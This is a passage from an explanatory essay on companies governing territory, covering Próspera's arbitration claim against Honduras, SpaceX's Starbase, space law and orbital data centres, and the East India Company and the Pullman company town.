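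That December the company filed a claim for about $10.8 billion under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The case went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that administers arbitration between foreign investors and governments. The claim equals roughly $1,000 for every Honduran, or nearly 30 per cent of the country's 2024 GDP of about $37 billion. It is about a hundred times what the company had invested, because most of it is for profits the city might have made over the coming decades. Claimants choose their own figures, so the amount reflects Próspera's ambitions more than what a tribunal would award.

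In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by a majority that both the amendment and the law were unconstitutional. The ruling applied from the day the zones were created (Sarmiento, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*). The judges held that the zones broke articles of the constitution that Congress may not amend, including those on how the country organises its territory and its courts.

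Under Honduran law, a guarantee that was never valid can't protect anybody. International law, however, does not normally allow a state to use its own constitution as an excuse for breaking a treaty, because otherwise any government could escape its promises by having a friendly court annul them.

Honduras first tried to stop the case by arguing that Próspera should have gone through Honduran courts before going abroad, but the tribunal rejected that objection in February 2025. In March 2026 the tribunal issued an order on splitting the case, a procedure in which arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction before they consider who was right and how much is owed. Quintero (2026) reported in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* that the arbitrators also planned to travel to Roatán and to La Ceiba on the mainland in October to inspect what the company had built.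 The visit suggests that they are interested in more than jurisdiction, although it could also help them decide whether there was a qualifying investment.

Castro's government had withdrawn from ICSID, effective August 2024. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention again on 6 March 2026, saying that membership "does not weaken the country; it strengthens it", according to ICSID (2026). The return took effect on 16 August, Proceso Digital reported in *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026). Neither decision affected Próspera's claim, which the company had filed while Honduras was still a member. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* warns that rejoining exposes a poor and indebted country to more such cases. But governments sometimes win them. In October an ICSID tribunal found it had no jurisdiction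 over a separate $460 million claim by the Mexican company JLL Capital, Sarmiento (2026) reported in *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en disputa internacional*.

### The civil prosecutor

The Supreme Court's earlier judgment on the zones returned to the news in September 2026, after Próspera named an official it called a "civil prosecutor" on 15 September, Honduras's independence day. Dagoberto Aspra, the lawyer who represents the Honduran state, had been considering talks with Próspera to settle its legal conflict with the state, according to Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. After the appointment, he filed a criminal complaint accusing the new prosecutor, Alberto Hernández Franks, and Próspera's technical secretary, Jorge Colindres, of treason and usurping public functions. Aspra argued that no appointment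 under an annulled law can be valid.

Aspra's office can't bring the charges itself, so in its complaint it asked the public prosecutors, a separate body, to investigate and preserve the evidence. The complaint didn't charge anyone or close the zone. The next day, Próspera proposed talks with Aspra's office and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

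Two months earlier, another part of the same government had apparently treated Próspera as a partner. Pineda (2026) writes in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Jesuit-run station Radio Progreso, that on 17 July the economy minister signed an agreement with Colindres recognising the zone as an intermediary with international investors. Pineda opposes the zones and was denouncing the agreement, so the editorial may describe its terms unfavourably. Businesses are still willing to work with Próspera too. In July the company announced a biotechnology collaboration with a subsidiary of Merck KGaA, a German drug and chemicals group, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

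Próspera has therefore defied a court, but not quite a state, because the rest of the state has not settled on a position. In another Radio Progreso editorial, *Próspera*, Flores (2026) complains that no branch of government apart from Aspra's office has done anything, even though the authorities did evict a protest camp of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people.

### The company's case and its critics'

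Próspera has a fairly strong argument. Honduras invited investors in and promised them stability, and its highest court approved the arrangement. A new government changed the rules after the company had spent its money. Nobody has to live in the zone, and anyone who dislikes it can drive to the rest of Roatán in a few minutes. If poor countries can break such promises without penalty, investors will demand higher returns on future projects or stay away.

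Critics reply that Honduras had no right to make the promise. Congress could pass the zone law only after removing judges who had ruled against an earlier zone law. Juan Orlando Hernández, the congressional leader who oversaw this, became president. An American court later sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, and Donald Trump pardoned him in 2025. The investors could have known much of this. Sandefur and Vaishnav warned in 2012 that a future government might revoke a charter, and a company that pays less for something because its legal status is doubtful has a weaker complaint if it loses it for that reason.

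People living next to the zone never agreed to it. The law let the state expropriate land to expand a zone, which alarmed residents of Crawfish Rock, the village beside Próspera. The company said it would never ask the state to do this, but the villagers had no other guarantee. Pineda says that in La Ceiba, where Próspera has a second site, the company is promoting projects on Garífuna land without consulting the people there.

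The freedom to leave, which advocates of private cities rely on, protects Próspera's residents fairly well but does not protect people in a village that was there before it.

### Power borrowed from treaties

Próspera has no army, and Honduras could send the police to Roatán at any time. The government probably hasn't because closing the zone by force would increase the damages the company could claim.

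The bill does not have to be certain to matter:

expected cost = chance of losing × likely award

As an invented example, suppose Honduran officials think they have a 30 per cent chance of losing and that the tribunal would then award a tenth of the claim. The expected cost is about $320 million, a little under 1 per cent of GDP and perhaps three times what the company invested. A finance minister could reasonably prefer to leave the zone alone if tolerating it costs less than that. A cautious minister would also consider the small chance of a much larger award.

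States made this threat possible through treaties. The American and Honduran governments signed the trade agreement, and 158 states have ratified the ICSID convention, which obliges them to treat an award of money like a final judgment of their own courts. If Próspera won and Honduras refused to pay, the company could ask courts abroad to seize Honduran commercial assets. But those courts could not seize embassies or most central bank reserves, and a state can leave awards unpaid for years, as Spain has done with several owed to renewable energy investors.

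The arbitrators' powers are also narrower than much of the commentary implies. Under the trade agreement, they can award money or order the return of property, though the state may pay instead of returning it. They cannot reinstate the zone law. Honduras therefore keeps final authority over Roatán, but using that authority may be very expensive.

This fits the view that states remain in command, but the treaties complicate it by letting a Honduran government that held office for a few years bind its successors for decades. Every other country that enforces arbitration awards helps to bind them. Whether this is a useful commitment or an abuse depends on whether that government had any right to make it.

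The arrangement also resembles the outside guarantor that Romer wanted and could not find, but it protects only investors, whereas Romer's guarantor was supposed to protect workers as well. A foreign shareholder in Próspera can go to ICSID, while a Honduran cleaner whom the company treats badly would have to rely on Próspera's arbitrators or on Honduran courts, whose authority inside the zone is part of the dispute.

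A company has this kind of leverage only if it is a foreign investor and the state has signed the right treaties. It has none against its own government, so in the United States companies have looked for other ways to run a city.

### Starbase

SpaceX got its city by following the ordinary rules. Texas lets the residents of a small community vote to incorporate it, and Starbase's residents did so in May 2025. Its mayor and two commissioners all ran unopposed, and the mayor was a SpaceX vice-president.

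A Texas city with fewer than 5,000 people has only the powers that state law gives it. Starbase can zone land, levy property tax within limits, and set up the police department and court it has been recruiting for. It cannot write its own commercial code, nor can it choose which country's medical regulations to follow, as a business in Próspera can. SpaceX had to ask the state legislature to give the city a say in closing the nearby public beach for launches.

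Starbase's powers are modest, but SpaceX has firm control over them. Unlike in most towns, one company employs most of the voters and owns most of the housing, so its hiring decisions also shape the electorate. The ballot is secret, and employees could vote against the company's candidates if anyone ran against them. None of this breaks Texas law, so it is harder to challenge in court than Próspera.

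Starbase's legal status as a city still gives people outside SpaceX some protection. Texas requires cities to hold open meetings, so the commission has to consider SpaceX's request for a property tax break in public. A landowner who objects to the city's zoning can sue in state court, which SpaceX does not control. The legislature could also change the city's powers, and SpaceX would have no treaty under which to challenge the change.

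Texas has courted SpaceX for years, and the company's city, Starbase, has never had to govern against the state's will. Legislators may never want to challenge the city. Starbase is evidence that a company can acquire a local government with the state's approval, but it is unclear what would happen if the state withdrew that approval.

### Freedom cities and Toronto

Some of Próspera's supporters hope to bring its model to the United States. In March 2023 Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land, which covers more than a quarter of the country. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the Freedom Cities Coalition, whose representatives included Próspera's chief of staff, was meeting officials and drafting legislation. The coalition wanted zones where companies could develop drugs, reactors and other technologies without the usual federal approvals.

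Freedom cities remain a proposal. The president can't exempt a place from Acts of Congress on his own, and a later Congress could repeal any exemption that this one granted. An American developer's best protection would be a contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that officials had promised to let them use. A developer with a carefully written contract might therefore have a claim for money similar to Próspera's, but would have to bring it in American courts.

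Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, tried to work with public authorities in Toronto and found them less accommodating. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, an agency of the city, provincial and federal governments, chose it to plan a 12-acre site called Quayside. The company wanted heated pavements, timber towers and sensors to collect data on how people used the streets. Its June 2019 plan ran to more than 1,500 pages and covered 190 acres. In it, the company also proposed new public bodies to oversee the district and its data, and a way for the company to share in rising land values.

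Waterfront Toronto had offered Sidewalk Labs 12 acres, not 190, and by the end of October it had made the company agree to return to the original site, pay market value for the land and store personal data in Canada. A civil liberties group had sued, and the project's best-known privacy adviser had resigned because outside companies would not have to anonymise the data they collected. In May 2020 Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

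Opponents often claim the end of the Toronto project as a victory, and they had certainly made it smaller and less profitable. But the pandemic was also a good reason to stop investing in city-centre property, and nobody can say which mattered more. The more useful lesson is that a government should settle its objections before it commits itself. Toronto's agency could refuse terms without owing damages because it owned much of the land and had not yet signed the final agreement, whereas Honduras began to refuse only after it had given its guarantee.

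### Whether private cities serve people well

A company's legal ability to keep control of a city doesn't show whether it can provide working services such as drainage. *Lessons from Gurgaon, India's Private City* (2014), by the economists Shruti Rajagopalan and Alex Tabarrok, examines how such services work in practice by comparing two Indian cities where companies supply what a municipality normally would.

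Gurgaon, outside Delhi, grew from about 120,000 people in 1991 to nearly 900,000 in 2011 and had no municipal corporation until 2008. Private developers built offices and housing with their own guards, generators, water supplies and even a fire service. This worked quite well inside each development but not between them. Some of the lorries that carried sewage away dumped it on empty land or in rivers, everyone pumped from the same falling groundwater, and thousands of diesel generators produced electricity at a much higher cost than one power station could have.

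Jamshedpur, in eastern India, did much better. Tata Steel has run the town since the early twentieth century, and it provides reliable power, clean water and sewage treatment, all of which are rare in Indian cities. Rajagopalan and Tabarrok think the crucial difference is that one company controls the whole town.

Suppose a developer saves $1 million by dumping sewage, which does $5 million of damage spread evenly across ten developments. The developer bears only $500,000 of the damage, so it profits from dumping. A company that controlled all ten developments would bear the full $5 million, so it would build a treatment plant.

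The same reasoning creates a problem for advocates of private cities, because a single company running a whole city would deal with the sewage but leave residents with no competitor nearby. Rajagopalan and Tabarrok suggest selling several city-sized areas to different developers, so that each would have a reason to build proper drains and people could still choose between them. But moving between cities is much harder for a family than moving between apartment blocks, so competition between cities would be weaker.

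The study compares two places with very different histories and has no control group, so it can illustrate the theory but can't test it. Tata also had a steelworks to staff and a reputation for paternalism, and a property company with neither might have behaved differently. Publicly run Indian cities also dump a lot of untreated sewage, so Gurgaon's failures may have as much to do with how fast it grew as with private ownership. Both cities also needed the state, since Haryana's government licensed Gurgaon's developers and Tata leases its land from the government.

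In a 2021 review for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises philanthropists, David Bernard and Jason Schukraft asked whether donors who want to help the world's poor should pay for charter cities. They considered three ways such cities might do good: by making their own residents richer, by giving the host country policies to copy, and by letting people experiment with new forms of government. They reviewed the literature on special economic zones and examined a cost-effectiveness model from the Charter Cities Institute, a non-profit that promotes charter cities.

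Rethink Priorities' "Intervention Report: Charter Cities" concluded that charter cities were unlikely to beat the best global health charities on direct benefits to residents. This result depended heavily on how much faster a charter city would grow than the country around it. Research using satellite images of night-time lights had found that most special economic zones grow at about the same rate as their host countries, unlike Shenzhen, the example admirers usually cite. The benefits could be larger if charter cities tested new policies and other governments copied them, but the report judged the evidence for this too thin to justify much funding.

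The review's main weakness is that it had no finished charter city to examine. An industrial park with a tax break may be a poor proxy for a city with its own courts, and could make such a city look either better or worse than it would be. Próspera could in principle have supplied better evidence, but it has more registered "e-residents" abroad than people living on the island, and since 2022 prospective residents have had to consider that Honduras might close it.

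## Whether companies could govern in space

A company settlement on Mars would be harder to leave than Próspera, whose residents can drive out. Its residents would need a spaceship, probably the company's own, and no police force on Earth could reach them quickly. Nobody lives on the Moon or Mars yet, so there is less evidence than for private cities. It consists of a treaty, a few national laws, some arguments about how settlements would work, and the satellites that companies are already launching.

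### The Outer Space Treaty

More than 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and three of its articles matter most for companies.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating the Moon, a planet or any other part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". Most space lawyers think a private person cannot own part of the Moon either, though a few people have concluded otherwise because the article mentions only national appropriation. A title to land is worth little unless a state will enforce it, and a state that enforced one on the Moon would be claiming authority over that land.

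Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew, even on another planet. American courts could therefore claim jurisdiction over a murder in a Martian habitat registered in the United States, even though the country had no claim to the surrounding land.

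The Outer Space Treaty has no police force or court of its own, and Barentine (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, considers it more aspirational than effective. An essay in the online magazine The Space Review argues that sovereign states will probably remain the responsible bodies in space, because a fundamental change in the law is unlikely. Both could be right, since the treaty is clear about which government must supervise a company but gives little detail on how strictly.

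### Owning the ice but not the crater

In 2015 Congress passed a law that lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell whatever they extract from the Moon or an asteroid. The law disclaims any American sovereignty over the place the material comes from. Its supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a trawler's owner can sell the catch without owning the ocean. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, partly to attract space-mining companies, and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2020, according to New Space Economy.

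The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, take the same position. More than 60 countries have now accepted that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The accords also provide for "safety zones" around operations, where others are expected to coordinate with the operator before doing anything that might interfere.

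Russia objected to the 2015 law at the United Nations, and neither Russia nor China has signed the accords. The critics' best legal argument is that Article II rules out appropriation by "use", which would cover mining a deposit until nothing remains. Some critics would prefer an international body to share out the resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for one, but fewer than 20 states belong to it, none of them a leading space power. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) contrasts the old description of space as "the province of all mankind" with a long American campaign of deregulation, which it blames for SpaceX's dominance.

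The fishing comparison works less well when good sites are scarce. The Moon's most useful ice lies in permanently shadowed craters near its south pole, close to a few ridges with almost constant sunlight. A company that put its equipment on the best ridge and announced a safety zone might keep competitors away. It would then have much of a landlord's power without owning the land or being sovereign over it.

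### The "free planet" clause

In October 2020, customers testing Starlink noticed an odd clause about Mars in its terms of service. Coverage Critic's *Starlink's Terms Of Service & Mars* (2020) records that California law would govern services on or around the Earth and the Moon. For services on Mars, or on the way there, the parties would "recognize Mars as a free planet" over which no Earth-based government had authority or sovereignty. They would resolve disputes through "self-governing principles" established in good faith when Mars was settled.

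Salmeri (2020), in *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says*, argues that the clause is void because international law applies throughout space and the United States must supervise SpaceX and keeps jurisdiction over the company's registered spacecraft and their crews. The treaty also treats Mars and the Moon alike, so SpaceX had no legal reason to accept Californian law on the Moon and reject it on Mars. Phaup, writing for a University of Richmond law journal, reaches the same conclusion. A contract between a company and its customer cannot remove American jurisdiction, just as a lease cannot remove the authority of the police in a flat.

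*Is Mars a "Free Planet," and May No Country Authorize Martian Activities?*, a post on the space-law blog Ground Based Space Matters, is more sympathetic to SpaceX. It points out that no country can own Mars, so the planet is free in at least that sense. It also argues that Article VI does not bind American companies until Congress passes a law to carry it out. Congress has never required a licence for farming or building houses on Mars, so for now an American company would not need one.

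This argument about permits is reasonable, but it does not show that Mars would be independent. SpaceX still needs a licence to launch, and the Federal Aviation Administration considers US treaty obligations when it reviews what a rocket will carry. Congress could also regulate Martian settlements at any time. One reader of the blog commented that all the money "spent in space" is really spent on Earth, where courts have jurisdiction.

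For the clause to matter, a settlement would have to survive without deliveries, and its owner would need to have few assets left on Earth that a court could seize. Governments would also have to lose interest in enforcing the treaty or withdraw from it, which any member can do with a year's notice. Salmeri accepts that a large, self-supporting community on Mars could eventually claim independence under the right to self-determination. But that right belongs to a people, not a company, so the settlers could invoke it against SpaceX as well as the United States.

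### Control of air, water and transport

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has argued since 2008 that tyranny would arise more easily in space than on Earth. In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, Cockell (2015) starts from the lack of breathable air, liquid water and food. Settlers would have to produce all three with shared machinery. Because one mistake could kill everyone, they would also need strict safety rules and people to enforce them. Whoever controlled the machinery and the rules could punish troublemakers in ways that few rulers on Earth can, and those troublemakers could not run away and live off the land.

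Settlers would also find it hard to tell necessary rules from oppressive ones. For example, a camera that checks a wall for cracks can also record who meets beside it. Cockell distinguishes external tyranny, which outsiders impose, from internal tyranny, which develops within a group. Moving to Mars might free people from external tyranny while making internal tyranny more likely. A company that kept Earth's governments out, as the Starlink clause proposed, would also keep out the courts its residents could appeal to.

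Cockell's remedy is "freedom engineering", designing a settlement so that nobody can monopolise what people need to live. In an interview for *Freedom Engineering in Space*, from Space Settlement Progress, he recommends several oxygen producers, several transport companies and as few surveillance devices as possible. Residents chosen by lot could attend meetings about oxygen production and publish reports on them.

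Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021) suggests giving every habitat its own version of MOXIE, a NASA experiment that made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. MOXIE produced at most about 12 grams an hour, and a person needs roughly 35, so each resident would need three running constantly at top output. A larger machine could produce more, but it would still need electricity and, as the blog notes, a catalyst. Whoever owned the power station or the catalyst supply could then have the same power over residents that the owner of the oxygen plant had before. Cockell concedes that a determined despot could get around such measures. In an essay published by Zeringue (2022), he says tyranny in space is not inevitable, but designers should assume it will emerge.

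Residents of a space settlement might not believe an owner's threat to cut off their air, because doing so would kill the workforce and ruin the investment. The people operating the valves would be settlers themselves, while the owner might well live on Earth. Smaller punishments would be much more credible, such as moving a critic to a worse cabin, withholding a spacesuit or refusing a seat on the next ship home.

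### What the settlement needs from Earth

Any early settlement on Mars would need medicines, computer chips and spare parts from Earth. Ships can make the trip efficiently only during a window of a few weeks every 26 months. According to *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, by the SpaceX investor a16z, the company calculates that moving a million people and millions of tons of cargo would take several thousand Starship flights, with more than ten launches a day during each window.

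This gives the American government a great deal of power over the owner. It could stop the launches, but that would hurt the settlers first, so freezing the company's bank accounts or prosecuting its executives would be better. Salmeri thinks a settlement's dependence on Earth would justify such outside authority until the settlers had a balanced government of their own.

The same dependence could strengthen the company's hold over residents, because the company would decide who and what travelled on its ships. A resident who asked for help just after a launch window closed would wait up to 26 months for the next one, and the journey would take roughly seven more. A judge or police officer might arrive nearly three years after the complaint, on a ship run by the company under investigation. A second transport company would reduce the problem, as would settling on the Moon instead, which is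 only a few days away.

The need for supplies is therefore a good reason to doubt that a company could soon be sovereign on Mars. It is a much weaker reply to Cockell, because a company fully subject to American law could still treat people on Mars badly if nobody in Washington was paying attention.

### A lasting lead in space resources

A company or country might gain more from machines in space than from settlers. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest could have a far larger economy than everyone else. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, considers whether this could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others would eventually catch up. If the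 leader had already taken most of the solar system's resources, the others could copy all its technology and still have far less to use it on.

Forethought is unsure whether the leader could take more than its share. A country with 60 per cent of the world economy might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, in which case space would preserve its lead without increasing it. A simple calculation shows when the leader would get more. Suppose that two rivals build solar collectors using robots that can also build more robots, that each rival's stock of collectors doubles every year, and that resources go to whoever arrives first. If one rival starts n years ahead and both continue until nothing is left,

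leader's share = 2ⁿ ÷ (2ⁿ + 1)

An organisation wins two-thirds of the resources with a lead of one year, 89 per cent with three years and 97 per cent with five. The formula does not include the rivals' economies on Earth, so even a fairly small organisation could win if it started early and nobody stopped it.

The argument depends on several technologies that do not exist at anything like the required scale. Rockets would have to be cheap, and robots would have to mine, refine and copy themselves far from Earth with little human help. AI would have to run the whole operation, and the owner would need enough raw materials and a use for the energy. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about the race to settle the solar system, questioned whether anything specific to space gave the first mover an advantage. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance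 (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) suggests some possible sources of advantage, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, and the ability to build with material already in space.

Rivals would probably resist an attempt to control space. The podcast's guests think SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and they discuss whether the country could then lock others out of space. They also discuss how rivals might jam, hack, fire lasers from the ground or attack launch sites in response. A company acting alone would be vulnerable to all of these, and to action by its own government.

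The law might not be much of an obstacle. Article II stops a company's government from annexing an asteroid, but under the 2015 law the company could own any material it removed from one.

### Data centres in orbit

The first large industry in space might be computing. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. That is about 70 times as many satellites as were working at the end of 2025. Each would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at an altitude of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

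SpaceX has approval but is still a long way from a working network. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch one satellite, and must have launched 10 per cent of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Going from 10 per cent to half in three years would mean launching about 365 satellites a day, compared with roughly seven a day in 2025.

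So far companies have launched only small computing systems. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) describes a 60-kilogram American test satellite carrying one advanced AI chip, and 12 Chinese satellites that have run an Alibaba model. Space is attractive because a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. The obstacle is the cost of launch, which was about $1,500 a kilogram in early 2026.

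| One gigawatt of computing | Estimated cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 a kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 a kilogram | $30.3 billion |

To bring launch costs down to $100 a kilogram, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times, but by early 2026 it had not reused the upper stage. Nobody could replace broken chips in orbit, so if 9 per cent failed each year, 38 per cent would be gone after five years. Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest models, so early systems would mostly run models that were already trained. Forethought does not expect orbital data centres to matter much before 2030 but thinks they could house much of the new capacity built in the following decade.

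Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, doubts that large orbital data centers can be cooled and notes that SpaceX relied on the idea when it sold shares. Forethought calculates that cooling is manageable, though nobody has flown the kind of radiator it assumes. A listener to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* put the chance of launch costs falling to $100 a kilogram by 2032 at less than 5 per cent.

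Moving to orbit would free a company from some regulators but not from its home government. The company would no longer need a local building permit or a connection to the electricity grid, and neighbours, who often block such projects on Earth, could not stop it. It would still need the FAA's permission to launch and the FCC's to use radio frequencies. The FAA's current site approvals limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for perhaps half a gigawatt of computing, while companies may build 100 gigawatts on the ground by 2030. The satellites would be on the American registry, and the staff controlling them would work on the ground, where a court could give them orders.

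Some harms might still have no regulator. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the FCC attached conditions on spectrum and interference and put off deciding part of the application. But Smith reports that the agency ruled effects on the environment and astronomy outside its jurisdiction, and that the American Astronomical Society complained that no other licensing agency can consider astronomy. Foreign governments have no say in the licence either, although the satellites would pass over their countries and occupy orbits they might want. Another essay in The Space Review warns that a few powers could capture what remains of accessible space.

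*In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) asks who owns data once it has left the Earth. In practice, a foreign ministry would be in much the same position as with an American cloud company, but might have even less influence. Brazil could threaten to seize equipment at Starlink's ground stations, but a data centre that reached its users directly by satellite might leave nothing in the country to seize.

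The US government would find enforcement harder too. Police can enter a building and turn off the power, but they cannot do that to a satellite, and shooting one down would scatter debris among other satellites. Officials would have to either rely on the operator's staff to obey or take over the control centre themselves.

The more immediate concern is that SpaceX controls the only rocket likely to make orbital computing affordable soon, and has also acquired xAI, a frontier AI company. The Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation, lists nine companies planning orbital data centres. Five are American, and only SpaceX has FCC approval. Competitors that get approval might still have to buy launches from SpaceX, as Amazon already does for some of its communications satellites.

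## What became of companies that governed in the past

Companies have governed hundreds of millions of people. The largest, the English East India Company, began as a group of London merchants and ended up ruling most of India.

### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the merchants of the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia and let them make laws that did not conflict with England's. Later monarchs granted the Company more powers. According to Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, it could raise its own forces from 1661, governed Bombay from 1669 and could mint money from 1677. The Crown had practical reasons to grant these powers. A voyage to Asia took about five months, too long for London to manage events there, and the Company paid for its own forts.

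For its first century and a half, the East India Company was mostly a trader and depended on the permission of India's Mughal emperors. In 1757 its troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

Once the East India Company could collect taxes, it no longer had to pay its soldiers from trading profits. Taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered land that yielded more taxes. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company had 20 million subjects, an income of five to six million pounds a year and an army of 50,000. By 1800 its forces were larger than England's own.

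The British government wanted a share, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year. That was only about 7 per cent of the income Clive described, but it gave ministers a reason to want the conquests to continue.

### Famine, bailout and a slow takeover

Drought ruined Bengal's harvest in 1769, and the famine that followed killed between one million and ten million people. Warren Hastings, who became the East India Company's governor there in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. The Company kept taxing the survivors, and it collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the drought. Bengal's inhabitants could not vote out the Company's directors, who lived in Britain.

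Parliament intervened when the East India Company ran out of money. War, corruption and the loss of tea sales in America had weakened its finances, and a banking crisis in 1772 made lenders reluctant to help. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) reports that leading figures thought the Company too big to fail. One wrote that its collapse would mean "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". Parliament granted a bailout of about £1.5 million and in exchange imposed the Regulating Act of 1773, which put a governor-general in charge in Bengal. The directors had said they would rather refuse the money than accept the terms.

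| Year | What the British state did | Years since the Company began taxing Bengal |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | bailed out the Company and created the post of governor-general | 8 |
| 1784 | set up a government board to supervise its rule | 19 |
| 1813 | ended its monopoly on trade with India | 48 |
| 1833 | ended its monopoly on trade with China, after which it only governed | 68 |
| 1858 | took over the government of India | 93 |

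The 1784 Act also forbade the Company to pursue "schemes of conquest". The Company went on to conquer much more land, and in 1856 it annexed the kingdom of Awadh. The ban was hard to enforce because it took ten months to send a question from London and get a reply from India. But governments in London often approved of the conquests afterwards.

Marcuzzi and Terzi think Parliament was slow to act because weakening the Company might have helped rival European powers. Many politicians also had a personal interest. When Parliament discussed putting the Company's territories under the Crown, nearly a quarter of its members held Company shares, which would have plummeted in value.

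Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude that states tended to act only after a crisis. This fits 1773 and 1858 well, but 1813 and 1833 less well. The Company's charter came up for renewal every 20 years, and merchants who wanted to trade with Asia themselves used the 1813 and 1833 renewals to campaign against its monopolies. Parliament could act without a crisis when a decision was due by a fixed date and a well-organised group wanted change.

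The East India Company's last crisis was the rebellion of 1857, which began among its own Indian soldiers. By one rough estimate, 800,000 Indians died in the fighting and in the famines and epidemics that came with it. The Crown took over the government of India the following year, and the Company existed mostly in name until it was dissolved in 1874.

Britain's takeover of the East India Company did not give Indians control of their government. They had no vote in the Parliament that decided the Company's future, and Britain ruled them for another 89 years. People who think states remain in command usually have in mind a contest between a company and its home state. The takeover settled that contest, but it did much less for the people whom the Company and Britain governed.

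### A government in its own right, or a delegate

Historians disagree about what the Company was before the state absorbed it. Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argues that it was a political body in its own right long before Plassey, collecting taxes, looking after public health, founding colonies and making war from early on. In 1689, the directors told their council in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India". They also told staff to obtain Mughal grants in the Company's name rather than the English nation's. On this view, the Company already had decades of practice at governing by 1765.

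Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Outsourcing Empire*, put more weight on the rulers who issued the charters, who wanted trade and influence overseas but lacked the money and ships to get them. They therefore lent some of their powers to companies, at a time when few people drew a clear line between public and private authority. By the nineteenth century European states could run empires themselves, and the British had come to think that companies should trade and leave governing to the state, so companies that did both had little purpose. States briefly revived them in Africa and the Pacific in the 1880s, but kept them under much tighter control.

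Srivastava offers evidence for a position between these two. She studied the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and found that their language changed after the conquest of Bengal. The directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in a 1698 petition to Parliament. In the 1770s they spoke only of rights, as if nobody had granted them. Hastings went further at his impeachment trial, claiming that the Company's powers over Benares came from Mughal law and not from Parliament. The trial lasted seven years and ended in his acquittal.

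The directors were fighting over money at the time, so they had every reason to use strong words, and they still appealed to their charter when it suited them. But the change is plausible, because a company that has governed for decades, with its own army and taxes, may well stop thinking of its power as lent by the state.

A government with the legal power to take back what it has delegated may still struggle to do so in practice. Parliament probably always had that power over the East India Company, but it got its first real opportunity to use it when the Company needed a loan. A richer company might not have given Parliament that opportunity.

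Other companies that governed lost power in different ways. The Dutch East India Company was effectively bankrupt when the state nationalised it in 1795. The Hudson's Bay Company, which once controlled a twelfth of the Earth's land surface, sold its privileges, and its territory passed to Canada in 1869. All three cases ended with a state in charge. The historian David Armitage complains in a review for the TLS (2021) that the people these companies ruled rarely appear in *Outsourcing Empire*. A history that left them out could make the outcome look better than it was.

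### Pullman and the American company town

American company towns were far smaller, and their residents were citizens who could vote in state and national elections. The best known was Pullman, which George Pullman's railway-carriage company built south of Chicago in the early 1880s. About 12,000 people lived there. The company owned some 2,200 houses and tenements, the streets, the church, the schools and the shops. It sold residents gas and water, and used their sewage to fertilise a farm whose celery and cabbages it sold in Chicago.

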